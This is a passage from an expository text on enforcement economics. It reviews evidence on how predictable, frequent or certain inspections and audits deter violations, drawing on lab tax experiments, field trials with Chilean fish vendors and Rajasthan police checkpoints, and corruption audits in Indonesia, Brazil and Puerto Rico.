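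The experiment supports irregular audits less strongly than its main comparison suggests, because that comparison also changes the number of audits and the size of the fine. With the low fine, seven irregular audits produced less cooperation than constant audits while the audits lasted, and about as much afterwards. A treatment with seven evenly spaced audits would have separated the effect of predictability from that of frequency, but the experiment didn't include one. Dai and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for future work, between audits exactly every five years and audits that come once every five years on average.

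### The bomb-crater effect

In many tax experiments, people cheat more just after an audit, even when the computer draws each audit independently and the chance of another is unchanged. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a bomb was unlikely to hit the same place twice.

People may comply less after an audit either because they misread chance and think a second audit is unlikely to follow so soon, or because they have just paid a fine and cheat to win the money back. If they misread chance, an audit should reduce compliance even among those who reported honestly and paid nothing. If they are trying to recoup losses, only those who paid a fine should cheat more, and they should do so without believing that the risk has fallen. According to Tan and Yim, Kastlunger and colleagues (2009) concluded that misreading chance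 was the main cause.

The beliefs that Dai and colleagues collected give this explanation some further support. The computer audited every group in round 22, and in the treatment with seven audits and a high fine, students' average belief that another audit would follow dropped in round 23, then rose again. Paying a fine had no significant effect on beliefs, and students who had just paid one tended to contribute more in the next round, whereas students trying to recoup their losses would be expected to contribute less. But the drop in round 23 is a single observation, and in most treatments with irregular audits, an audit in one round had no reliable effect on beliefs in the next.

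The effect does not appear in every experiment. Tan and Yim write that they found it under the 40 percent audit rate, but their estimate of the change in cheating after detection is close to zero and not statistically significant. Under the rule with at most two audits, after being caught, participants cheated less the next time they had a high income. That response is reasonable, because an audit under this rule is a sign that few other people are reporting low incomes, so cheating again may also carry a high risk.

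The timing of audits over a longer period may also matter. Some experiments found an "echo effect", in which early audits have a stronger and more lasting influence than later ones. Kastlunger and colleagues told participants the average audit rate but not when the audits would come. Dai and colleagues report that compliance in that experiment was higher when the audits were concentrated near the start. Tan and Yim found no consistent sign of this effect.

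Where the bomb-crater effect does occur, inspectees treat a random schedule as if it were predictable. Suppose the plating works has a one-in-five chance of being inspected every day, but its manager believes that the day after a visit is safe. With about 50 visits a year, the firm dumps on about 50 days, and the inspector catches it on ten of them. The firm saves $50,000 and pays $60,000 in fines, so the mistake loses money, but the river still receives 40 or 50 days of untreated waste that the firm would have treated if it had understood the odds.

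The manager might learn from those ten fines. Outside the laboratory, though, the belief that inspectors won't return soon after a visit is often correct, because many agencies seldom do. An agency that adopts a random schedule but cancels back-to-back visits because they look wasteful would make the belief correct again.

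## Two field trials that randomised the inspection schedule

Outside the laboratory, an inspectee can move a violation to a day or place where it expects no inspector, or hide the violation when an inspector arrives. Researchers have studied both responses in two field trials, one with fish vendors in Chile and one with drunk drivers in India. In each trial, they worked with the enforcing agency and randomly chose who would face a predictable schedule and who would face an unpredictable one.

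### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more hake than any other fish, and overfishing threatens its survival. The ban is hard to enforce at sea because most of the hake comes from small boats that go out at night from hundreds of coastal villages. The national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, therefore chose to police the vendors who sell fish in outdoor markets. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a trial they ran with the agency during the September 2015 ban.

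The vendors move between markets in groups known as circuits. A circuit might sell in one neighbourhood every Sunday and Wednesday and in another every Tuesday and Friday. The trial covered 106 circuits in five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall in the market. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The officials had instructions on where and when to go but didn't know about the study.

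The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspection and left 23 without it. They varied the frequency and predictability of the visits, as the table shows.

| Circuits | One visit a week | Two visits a week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Unpredictable schedule | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Total | 49 | 34 | 83 |

On the predictable schedule, inspectors came at the same times every week, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. On the unpredictable schedule, the researchers drew the days at random but kept the number of visits per week the same. This is the block calendar from the plating works, with a week as the block, so the schedule was still partly predictable.

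To measure violations, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer, and none knew which circuits the agency was inspecting. They made about 900 visits to stalls during the month. The agency's inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they searched, about a third of the rate that the shoppers found.

The next table shows how much each schedule changed the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake in any form, compared with circuits without inspections. The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if its size is at least about twice its standard error.

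| Schedule | Change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| Two visits a week | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | −16.2 | 9.0 |

The unpredictable schedule reduced sales by 13 points more than the predictable one. If the two schedules were equally effective, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.036). The gap between one and two visits a week was 9 points. If the number of visits made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 28 percent of the time (p = 0.280).

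Sales also fell by 36 points in the circuits without inspections, so the effects in the table come on top of a large general decline. Before the inspections began, hake sales were 9 or 10 points higher in the circuits due for inspection than in the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it means that part of the estimated effect may be a return to normal. The uninspected group was also small, and only nine of the 106 circuits were assigned neither inspections nor the information campaign that ran at the same time.

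The inspectors didn't follow the plan exactly. Nearly a third of the circuits due for inspection had no recorded visit, either because the inspectors never went or because they didn't write it down. Circuits on the unpredictable schedule had 2.7 recorded visits on average and those on the predictable schedule had 2.4, so the two schedules differed slightly in frequency as well as predictability. In the circuits with a predictable weekly visit, vendors who saw any inspectors saw them only twice in the month on average, which is barely enough to reveal a pattern.

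Even so, some evidence suggests that vendors moved their sales to avoid the inspectors. In the second half of September, vendors sold less hake in circuits where inspectors had visited several markets than in circuits where they had kept returning to one. With the number of visits held constant, each extra market visited lowered the share of stalls selling hake by about 9 percentage points. In circuits with more than two markets, vendors also shifted their sales towards weekdays on which no inspector had come. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the agency chose which market to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience. Vendors had also sold less on those weekdays earlier in the month, so part of the shift could be a recovery.

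### Hidden fish and "frozen" fish

The shoppers also found vendors using two defensive actions, costly steps that let a violator escape punishment even when inspected. Some vendors hid the hake, often in a cooler behind their price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban.

The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who said their fish had been caught in August and frozen. This claim was usually false. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls with one. Selling "frozen" hake also became more common as September went on, even though fish caught in August would have cost least to store at the start of the month.

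Both practices make the fish harder to sell, because vendors attract customers by displaying it and customers prefer it fresh. Vendors seem to have adopted them only because of the inspectors. In inspected circuits, 7.2 percent of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2 percent sold it hidden. The shoppers found neither practice in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. In uninspected markets closer by, about 4 percent of vendors sold hake hidden or "frozen", perhaps because they had heard about the inspections.

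Because of these actions, an agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated how much hake its inspections protected. In circuits with inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points compared with circuits that had neither. The share selling hake in any form fell by only 13.0 points, with a standard error of 8.9, so chance could explain that drop.

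### A visit frightens and teaches

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the vendors' behaviour with a model in which each inspection has two opposite effects. It makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages selling. But the vendor also learns how inspectors work, such as which coolers they don't open, and can then more easily sell without paying a fine.

A vendor starts with a belief about the chance of a visit on any given day and revises it with experience. In the simulations, a new vendor behaves like someone who has seen two visits in 40 days, which puts the chance at 5 percent. A visit the next day raises it to 3 in 41, or 7.3 percent. In general, after n more days with Y visits, the belief is (2 + Y)/(40 + n).

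Every day, the vendor chooses the best of three options:

- Selling openly earns the profit from the hake, minus the fine times the believed chance of a visit.
- Selling defensively earns the same profit, but the expected fine shrinks by the chance that the trick works. The vendor also pays the cost of the trick.
- Not selling earns nothing.

In the simulations, the chance that the trick works rises with the number of visits the vendor has seen, from 8 percent after five visits to 35 percent after six and 62 percent after seven, and levels off at 70 percent. If the fine is $200, the other settings correspond to a daily profit from hake of $6 to $17, depending on the vendor, and a cost of about $1 for the trick.

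The table shows two inspection rates under these settings, assuming visits arrive exactly at the average rate. The cost of selling is the expected fine plus the cost of any trick, calculated for whichever way of selling is cheaper. Vendors sell hake if their profit exceeds this cost.

| Days since inspections began | Visits on 50% of days: cost of selling | Share who sell | Visits on 30% of days: cost of selling | Share who sell |
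|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | 60% | $10 | 60% |
| 10 | $27 | 0% | $20 | 0% |
| 20 | $13 | 32% | $18 | 0% |
| 30 | $16 | 9% | $11 | 55% |

After ten days, fear of inspection has stopped all the vendors from selling. After 20 days, the vendors who face frequent inspection have seen ten visits and know how to hide their fish, so a third of them are selling again. The others have seen only six visits and are still learning to hide theirs. After 30 days, both groups know how to hide their fish, and selling is easier for the vendors who face fewer visits.

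Frequent inspection is therefore worse only temporarily. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, it did worse between about the 12th and 24th periods and better afterwards. Once vendors have learned all they can, more inspection always reduces selling. By the paper's formula, a probability of inspection above 26 percent would eventually stop even the vendor with the most to gain, so the case for limiting inspections is much stronger for a temporary rule, such as a one-month ban, than for a permanent one.

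In *Deterring Fraud by Looking Away* (2016), Deniz Okat makes a related argument for inspecting less. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say that Okat's model and their own both predict that random and infrequent audits delay the discovery of an audit's weaknesses. If so, an inspector should sometimes make fewer visits than possible, even when extra visits cost nothing.

This argument assumes that the loopholes stay open. Inspectors can learn from visits too, and an agency that keeps finding suspicious "frozen" hake could start fining the vendors, as the ban already allowed. Vendors would then learn less from each visit, and the agency would have less reason to hold back on visits. The model leaves out this response. It also assumes that vendors learn equally from every visit, whether or not they are hiding fish at the time.

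In the model, too, unpredictable schedules are best only under some conditions. If the agency has enough visits to deter vendors in every market, it should spread them evenly. If it has too few, the best long-run policy is to concentrate them on one market, for the same reason that Lazear's police sometimes announce where they are watching.

### How strong is the case against frequent inspection?

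The frequency result became the best-known finding of the trial. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) wrote that high-frequency monitoring "backfires". VoxDev's general-audience summary, *Catch and release* (2021), says that less frequent enforcement "increases overall compliance".

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 26 points in favour of one visit a week to 7 points in favour of two. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak acknowledge in the 2022 version that the gap is "not statistically distinguishable", although they still say frequent inspection backfired.

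The low number of actual visits is another reason for doubt. Circuits assigned to one visit a week averaged 1.4 recorded visits in the whole month, and more than a third had none. Circuits assigned to two visits a week had about four. Simulated vendors needed about six visits to learn to hide their fish effectively. Real vendors may learn faster, but it would be surprising if such a small amount of inspection worked best because of its frequency.

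The frequency result also cannot test the model, because the model allows more frequent visits to raise or lower sales in the short run. The researchers therefore looked for more specific signs of learning in the daily data and found several. Vendors responded similarly to one and two visits a week at the start of the month, but by the end, those visited twice a week were selling more than those visited once. The earliest visits to a market also reduced sales more than later ones did.

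The clearest sign is the spread of defensive actions. They were rare at the beginning of September, but by the end of the month nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or "freezing" it. After a fourth visit, almost every vendor still selling hake hid or "froze" it. These percentages cover only vendors who kept selling, so they would rise even if open sellers simply stopped selling hake. However, defensive selling also became more common as a share of all stalls. There is good evidence that vendors learned to evade inspectors, but only weak evidence that they learned so much from a second weekly visit that it did more harm than good.

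The researchers registered the trial on 15 September 2015, halfway through the ban, and their plan did not include the tests of learning. They could not have planned all of these tests, because they only discovered the "frozen" fish during the trial. But researchers who choose tests after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance, so a second trial would be valuable. Gonzalez-Lira's curriculum vitae (2024) lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

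### An alternative to inspection

The agency also tried to reduce demand for hake. It posted letters to about 20,000 households, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the September ban. The researchers randomly chose which areas received this campaign, so each circuit had inspections, the campaign, both or neither.

The campaign alone reduced the share of stalls selling any hake by 13.1 percentage points (standard error 7.4), about as much as inspections alone. Combining the two was hardly better than either one. Vendors in areas with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" their fish, since neither tactic helps sell hake to customers who don't want it.

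Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also estimated the cost of each hake that the agency saved.

| Policy | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|
| Information campaign | $4.98 |
| All inspections | $6.05 |
| Unpredictable inspections | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | $4.13 |
| Two inspections a week | $17.79 |

The unpredictable schedule cost about 10 percent more because inspectors had to be available on more days, but it still cost much less per fish saved. These figures are as uncertain as the effect estimates behind them, especially for the comparison between one and two inspections a week. After the trial, the government expanded the information campaign for the 2016 ban and ran similar campaigns for three other species. It expected vendors to find further ways around inspections, whereas it could repeat the campaign without redesigning it.

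### Drunken drivers in Rajasthan

The Indian trial took place in Rajasthan, where police had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report on a crackdown they designed with the state police. It began with a pilot in 2010 and continued with a larger round in 2011. Together, the two rounds covered 223 police stations, of which 147 set up roadside checkpoints and 76 served as a control group.

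Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. In 75 stations, the police always tried to use the best place on the best day of the week. In the other 72, they rotated among all three places on random days. The researchers also varied the number of checkpoints between one and three a week and the length of the crackdown between one and three months. All checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m. A driver who failed a breath test lost the vehicle temporarily and usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees, or about $50.

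A station with two checkpoints a week held two whether it rotated them or kept them at a fixed site. Rotation spread them over three roads, so each road averaged only two checkpoints in three weeks, compared with six at a fixed site.

The police carried out 63 percent of the planned checkpoints that surveyors went to observe. The rate was about the same for fixed and rotating sites. At some stations, special teams from the district reserve force ran the checkpoints instead of local officers. These teams were more reliable and caught more drunk drivers, but had no clear additional effect on accidents.

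Banerjee and colleagues write in their abstract that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent. The main text and tables of the 2024 version show that these figures are averages for all stations with checkpoints, including those with a fixed site, and that the effects of rotation alone were larger. The abstract of an earlier version, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), has the same wording.

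The table separates the two plans and covers the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The rows for all teams are averages of the published estimates for local officers and special teams, weighted by the number of stations that used each.

| Change at night | Fixed site | Rotating sites | All stations with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, local officers | −8% | −35% | −21% |
| Accidents, all teams | −4% | −30% | −17% |
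| Deaths, local officers | −22% | −36% | −28% |
| Deaths, all teams | −18% | −31% | −25% |

Rotation had a clear advantage over fixed sites in reducing accidents. If the two were equally effective, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The difference in deaths would arise by chance about half the time, so the trial can't show that rotation saves more lives. An average station had only one night death about every two months, which makes any estimate of the effect on deaths imprecise. Fixed sites had no statistically clear effect on either accidents or deaths.

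Daytime accidents did not change significantly, as expected, because the checkpoints ran only in the evening. The effect of rotation on night accidents was almost as strong in the 90 days after the crackdown as during it. Three rotating checkpoints a week seemed to reduce accidents more than one or two, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish how much each extra checkpoint adds.

At the fixed sites, the police caught fewer and fewer drunken drivers as the weeks passed, and the decline was greater in stations with more checkpoints a week. At the rotating sites, the number caught hardly fell. Accident records for the whole area suggest that many drunken drivers avoided the fixed sites by taking another road, so the decline at those sites is not good evidence that the checkpoints reduced drunken driving.

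After the crackdown ended, the police held a final checkpoint at the second-best site in each area to see what was happening away from the best one, though not every station took part. In areas with rotating sites, they caught 63 percent fewer drunken drivers there than in control areas. In areas with a fixed site, where they had never checked the second-best site before, they caught about 32 percent fewer, but this estimate is less certain. Evidently, not all drivers had moved from the best site to the second-best one. Banerjee and colleagues developed a model of learning to explain where drivers went.

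### How drivers learn about a crackdown

Their model is a multi-armed bandit model, named after the slot machines once called one-armed bandits. A gambler in front of several machines can find out which pays best only by playing them. Trying an unfamiliar machine may lose money now but provides information for later. A drunken driver faces a similar choice between roads with an unknown risk of meeting the police.

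Each night, a potential drunk driver in the model either takes one of three roads or stays at home. The driver has beliefs about whether a crackdown is under way, how soon it will end and how likely a checkpoint is on each road. A driver who meets a checkpoint learns that the crackdown is still on and that the road is riskier than they thought. A driver who meets none can't tell whether the crackdown has ended or the police were on another road. A driver who stays at home learns nothing, so they may keep staying at home long after the crackdown has ended.

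Banerjee and colleagues estimated the drivers' initial beliefs by finding the values that best reproduced the arrests and accidents in the trial. The estimates imply that drivers expected a crackdown to be very short, with a 21 percent chance of ending after any given night and so only about an even chance of lasting more than three. This fits what senior officers said about earlier traffic campaigns, which had usually consisted of one or two checkpoints.

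| Road | Expected chance of a checkpoint during a crackdown | Experience behind this belief |
|---|---|---|
| Best site | 14.5% | Almost none |
| Second-best site | 11.9% | About 8 nights |
| Third-best site | 6.2% | Almost none |

The last column measures how firmly the drivers held each belief. On the road with the best site, meeting one checkpoint would raise a driver's expected chance of a checkpoint from 14.5 percent to nearly 100 percent, and one trip without a checkpoint would then lower it to about 50 percent. On the second road, meeting a checkpoint would raise it only from 12 to 21 percent.

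These beliefs can explain the results of the final checkpoint. If the police check only the best site, drivers who meet them there realise that a crackdown has begun. Many then avoid the second road, which they already believe is risky during a crackdown, even though the police never go there. The third road seems safer, and drivers have a reason to try it because they know little about it. In areas with a fixed site they find no police there and keep using it, while in areas with rotating sites they eventually meet a checkpoint there too.

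The model reproduces the pattern of arrests well, but it underestimates the advantage of rotation. Fixed sites reduce accidents by about 13 percent in the simulated data and about 4 percent in the trial, while rotating sites reduce them by 19 percent in the simulated data and about 30 percent in the trial. Several of the estimates are very uncertain, including how much drivers dislike meeting the police and how firmly they hold their beliefs about how long a crackdown will last.

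### The best crackdown depends on what drivers believe

The researchers then used the model to design better crackdowns. They gave each police station 20 checkpoints over at most 120 days, and searched for the best crackdown length and the best share of checkpoints to place on the main road. The dates within the crackdown were random. The table shows the results for drivers with the estimated beliefs and for drivers who already know how the police usually conduct a crackdown.

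| Drivers' beliefs | Police announce the start | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunken driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | Anywhere from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given what drivers in Rajasthan actually believed, the police should spread their checkpoints over all three roads for more than three months. Drivers expected the crackdown to end within days and thought the police were unlikely to check the third road, and the police need time to prove them wrong on both points.

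If drivers already have correct beliefs, they only need to learn that a crackdown has started. The police can inform them fastest by holding almost all the checkpoints on the busiest road. A driver who meets one then expects the crackdown to last about 20 days and knows that the other roads carry some risk too. The police still need to hold a tenth of their checkpoints on those other roads, because otherwise drivers would know those roads were safe.

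This result means that the best degree of concentration can change as inspectees learn. A police force that starts with even rotation might later concentrate on the main road, as long as it has a reputation for checking the others. The result doesn't mean that a predictable schedule is best for experienced drivers, because the checkpoint dates and the choice of road are still random, although one road is much more likely than the others.

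The simulations with correct beliefs are much more speculative than the trial. No driver in Rajasthan had such beliefs, and the simulations rest on the assumptions that drivers would hold them with near certainty and that the police carry out every checkpoint. When the researchers allowed for missed checkpoints, the best campaign for drivers with correct beliefs became about twice as long, though the police still held at least 90 percent of the checkpoints on the main road. Banerjee and colleagues say that the case with an announcement and correct beliefs takes the model far from its original setting.

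Banerjee (2017) entered the trial in a public registry in August 2017, almost six years after the fieldwork, so the entry can't show which analyses the researchers had planned in advance. Keniston, one of the researchers, lists the paper under the journal *Econometrica* on a university web page, without giving a year.

### Timing in Chile, place in Rajasthan

Both trials support unpredictable inspection, but they varied different things. In Chile, the researchers varied the day of the visit. This also changed which market the inspectors reached, because the vendors on each circuit sell in different markets on different days. In Rajasthan, the researchers mainly varied the place, although the rotating checkpoints were also held on random days, while the fixed ones were always held on the best day of the week. Neither trial varied only the timing of visits to a single site, which is the case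 most of the theory describes.

In both trials, much of the advantage of an unpredictable schedule seems to have come from preventing displacement, the shift of violations to times or places without inspection. Vendors could sell at another market and drivers could take another road. A firm like the plating works can't move to another town when the inspector comes, but it has a similar option if it can store its waste until the inspector has left. The trials are therefore a better guide to the behaviour of firms that can store waste than of firms that have to discharge every day.

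The trials also measured different outcomes. The mystery shoppers observed the violation itself, which is rare in research on enforcement. The police records in Rajasthan show accidents and deaths but not whether a driver had been drinking. But they cover each station's whole area, so the results wouldn't improve if drivers just switched roads within it.

Both trials introduced serious enforcement where people weren't used to it. Surveyors who visited control stations in Rajasthan on 925 nights saw a checkpoint on only seven. In Chile, vendors already knew about the ban, but 2015 was the first year the agency enforced it consistently. The measured effects therefore include the surprise of being inspected at all. People whom the same agency has inspected for decades know its habits, and may respond less to an extra visit but more to a change in the pattern.

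The two trials give opposite estimates of the effect of inspecting more often. Vendors in Chile sold more hake with two visits a week than with one, while accidents in Rajasthan fell most with three rotating checkpoints a week, but neither difference is statistically clear. The settings also differed in how much evaders could learn from an inspection. Vendors can see where inspectors don't look when they search a stall, whereas drunk drivers learn little at a checkpoint about how to pass a breath test.

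## Evidence on how often to inspect and whom

The researchers in Chile and Rajasthan changed when and where inspectors appeared. Other researchers have changed how many inspectees an agency visits, or how it picks them. Several of their studies are about audits, in which the inspector examines records and finished work. An auditor can discover a violation from a year ago, whereas the inspectors in Chile could catch only vendors who had hake on the morning of the visit.

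Suppose the regulator fits the plating works with a sealed meter that records each day's untreated waste water, and reads it once a year on a date the firm knows. If the firm pays $6,000 for each recorded day of dumping, it never dumps, because dumping saves only $1,000 a day. Without the meter, an annual visit on a known date would prevent dumping only on that day. The meter makes the inspection backward-looking, meaning that it reveals past violations, while an ordinary visit is present-looking.

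A backward-looking inspection can deter even when its date is known, but the penalty has to grow with the violation. A flat fine of $6,000 would do little to deter a firm that had saved $250,000 by dumping for 250 working days. The firm also has to think its meter is likely enough to be read. Suppose the fine is $6,000 for each day of dumping. If the regulator reads the meters of one plant in five, drawn by lot, each day of dumping costs $1,200 in fines on average, which is more than the $1,000 the firm saves. If the regulator reads one in 25, the average cost is $240 and the firm dumps all year.

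### A certain audit in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) used 608 villages on Java to test an audit that officials knew was coming. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. A typical grant was $8,800, more than a village government usually spent in a year. Village officials could steal from it by billing for rock that never arrived or for the wages of people who had worked for free.

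The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, Olken's staff announced that the agency would certainly audit the road. They made the announcement after the village had fixed its budget but before construction began, and the agency followed up with a letter. The auditors could come during construction or afterwards, and would present their findings at an open village meeting.

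To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows off the truck, so the team built four short test roads to measure normal losses. The villages didn't know in advance that the engineers would come.

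| Part of the project | Spending missing, usual audit risk | Spending missing, certain audit | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | 6% |
| Road and extras such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | 3% |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% | 14% |
| Unskilled labour only | 31.2% | 23.1% | 48% |

One version of the analysis gives a fall of only 4.8 percentage points for the road, but most give about eight. The engineers finished their survey before the final round of audits, so the villages were mostly responding to the threat of an audit. To make the threat credible, the agency had already audited one village in each subdistrict during construction. Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the others awaiting an audit.

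The audit still worked despite the months of warning because an official who had left out rock couldn't put it back without rebuilding the road. Officials could still have tidied up the paperwork, which is worth checking because the auditors' marks for administration tracked the missing money, while their marks for the road itself did not. Olken therefore compared both the accounts and the engineers' estimates with the original budgets. Villages facing an audit seem to have spent more on their roads, rather than just reporting their spending more carefully, though this result is statistically uncertain.

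Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was guaranteed. The auditors found some fault in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or an informal tender, and rarely enough to prosecute anyone. More often, officials who had stolen money had to return it publicly. Where the village head faced an election within two years, an estimated 6 percent of the money went missing when an audit was guaranteed. A guaranteed inspection therefore deters less than one might expect unless it produces usable evidence and somebody acts on it.

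Some officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors didn't check. In villages facing an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30 percent. Officials who wanted a better road might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because the audits gave no clear advantage to people with many other social ties in the village.

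An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, but auditing every project isn't necessarily the best policy. Olken points out that a 25 or 50 percent risk of audit might achieve most of the benefit, while the cost of auditing is roughly proportional to the number of audits. That would be true if each increase in risk reduced theft by less than the one before. The experiment compared only 4 percent with 100 percent, so it didn't measure how theft responds to risks in between.

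More audits may also weaken other kinds of monitoring. In the same experiment, Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and found little effect on total theft. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that these attempts to involve villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages without the audit, but not in villages with it. They argue that people monitor officials less when they expect a credible auditor to do it. An agency that adds audits where villagers already monitor officials may therefore gain less than the average figures suggest.

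### One audit risk, three kinds of conduct

In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities by public lottery and checking how they had spent federal money. Litschig and Zamboni (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, describe an experiment they designed with the agency. In May 2009, the agency drew 120 municipalities, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to their mayors. This gave each of the 120 a 25 percent risk of an audit, compared with about 5 percent a year for the other 5,400 or so.

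The mayors knew when the audits would happen but not whether their own municipality would be audited. The higher audit risk applied to everything the auditors examined, but it affected only one of the three activities that Litschig and Zamboni studied.

| Activity | Main evidence available to auditors | Worst likely penalty | Effect of the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods and services | Documents for each step of a purchase | Prison, fines and loss of job | Share of purchases with signs of corruption fell by about 15 points |
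| Health care | Household surveys about the service | Loss of job | None detected |
| Cash benefits for poor families | Visits to households, health and school records | Loss of the benefit | None detected |

The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases also fell, by about 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could restrict who was allowed to bid. Corruption was already less common in open auctions, and the higher audit risk made no difference there.

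Health care had plenty of room for improvement. Many residents reported that no doctor or dentist had seen them when they needed one, or that the health post was shut during its opening hours. But staff could dispute these complaints, and auditors who came months later couldn't establish who was right, because a doctor's absence may leave only conflicting memories. Purchases leave files, so the same audit could examine past purchases but was mostly limited to current attendance.

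Litschig and Zamboni offer two explanations, this difference in proof and the difference in penalties. The experiment can't separate them, because the activity that was easier to prove also carried heavier penalties. Neither explanation applies to benefit fraud, where families and local administrators were already following the rules, perhaps because neighbours and programme staff can easily see how many children a family has and roughly what it earns.

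The corruption figures come from the audits themselves, so they are less independent than Olken's measurements from holes dug in the road. They also rest on 30 audited municipalities from the high-risk group, compared with up to 90 from the rest of the country. Officials might have shifted corrupt purchases to funds from other sources, which the agency didn't audit, or to a later year when the audit risk was back to normal. Litschig and Zamboni had no data to rule this out.

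On the figures alone, a 20-point rise in audit risk in Brazil achieved about as much as a 96-point rise in Indonesia. This fits a concave response curve, but the comparison is very rough because the studies measured corruption differently. Olken measured money that had disappeared, while Litschig and Zamboni often had to count the whole amount under inspection whenever auditors found a corrupt purchase, because the reports seldom stated how much was affected.

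### Lotteries and fixed timetables

The Brazilian agency held repeated lotteries, so some municipalities were drawn more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. The lotteries determined which municipalities were in each group, so a difference in corruption should be an effect of the earlier audit. They used audits from July 2006 to March 2013 and counted the irregularities that the agency classed as more serious than mismanagement.

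Municipalities with a past audit had about 8 percent less corruption. Auditors found 2.5 corrupt acts per inspection order on average, so this is about one fewer for every five orders. Mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, did not decline. An audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by a further 7.5 percent in places with local media, where the mayor was likely to hear about it. After the police arrested one mayor over an audit in 2010, a local blog reported that the mayor of a nearby town had fled.

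These results are the opposite of the bomb-crater effect, in which people in laboratory experiments cheated more just after an audit. The Brazilian rules gave mayors some reason to relax after an audit, because their municipality was then exempt for between three and 12 lotteries, depending on the year. But auditors examined the previous three or four years of spending, not just current spending, so an audit soon after the exemption ended could still expose money stolen during it.

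Avis and colleagues attribute the decline to what mayors learned from audits. The agency held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, so mayors couldn't calculate their risk of being audited during a four-year term. That risk ranged from about 9 percent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26 percent in Rio de Janeiro. An audit in a mayor's own municipality or a neighboring one would make the risk seem higher. An audit also raised the chance of subsequent legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by 20 percent. In a model fitted to the data, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 percent of the fall in corruption.

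In simulations using the model, if mayors thought an audit 10 percent more likely (22 percent instead of 20, for example), corruption would fall by 14.6 percent among those in their first term and by 9.3 percent among those in their second and last. Making legal penalties 10 percent heavier would reduce corruption by about 9.8 percent. The simulations assume that mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risk as the model describes, but they suggest that audit frequency matters most to officials who can still run for reelection.

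Puerto Rico's government audited its municipalities on a timetable that mayors could predict. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited afterwards. Corruption was considerably lower in the first group, by about 67 percent according to Litschig and Zamboni's summary. But those municipalities were no less corrupt in later audits, even though their mayors were re-elected more often. Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who responded to scrutiny but remained corruptible.

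These audits also examined past conduct, so knowing the date didn't let a mayor erase the evidence. But a mayor who knew the timetable also knew whether voters would have fresh findings at the next election. He or she could behave well for one term and return to misconduct when the next report was due after an election. Predictability can therefore weaken even an inspection of past conduct if the penalty depends on when the results come out.

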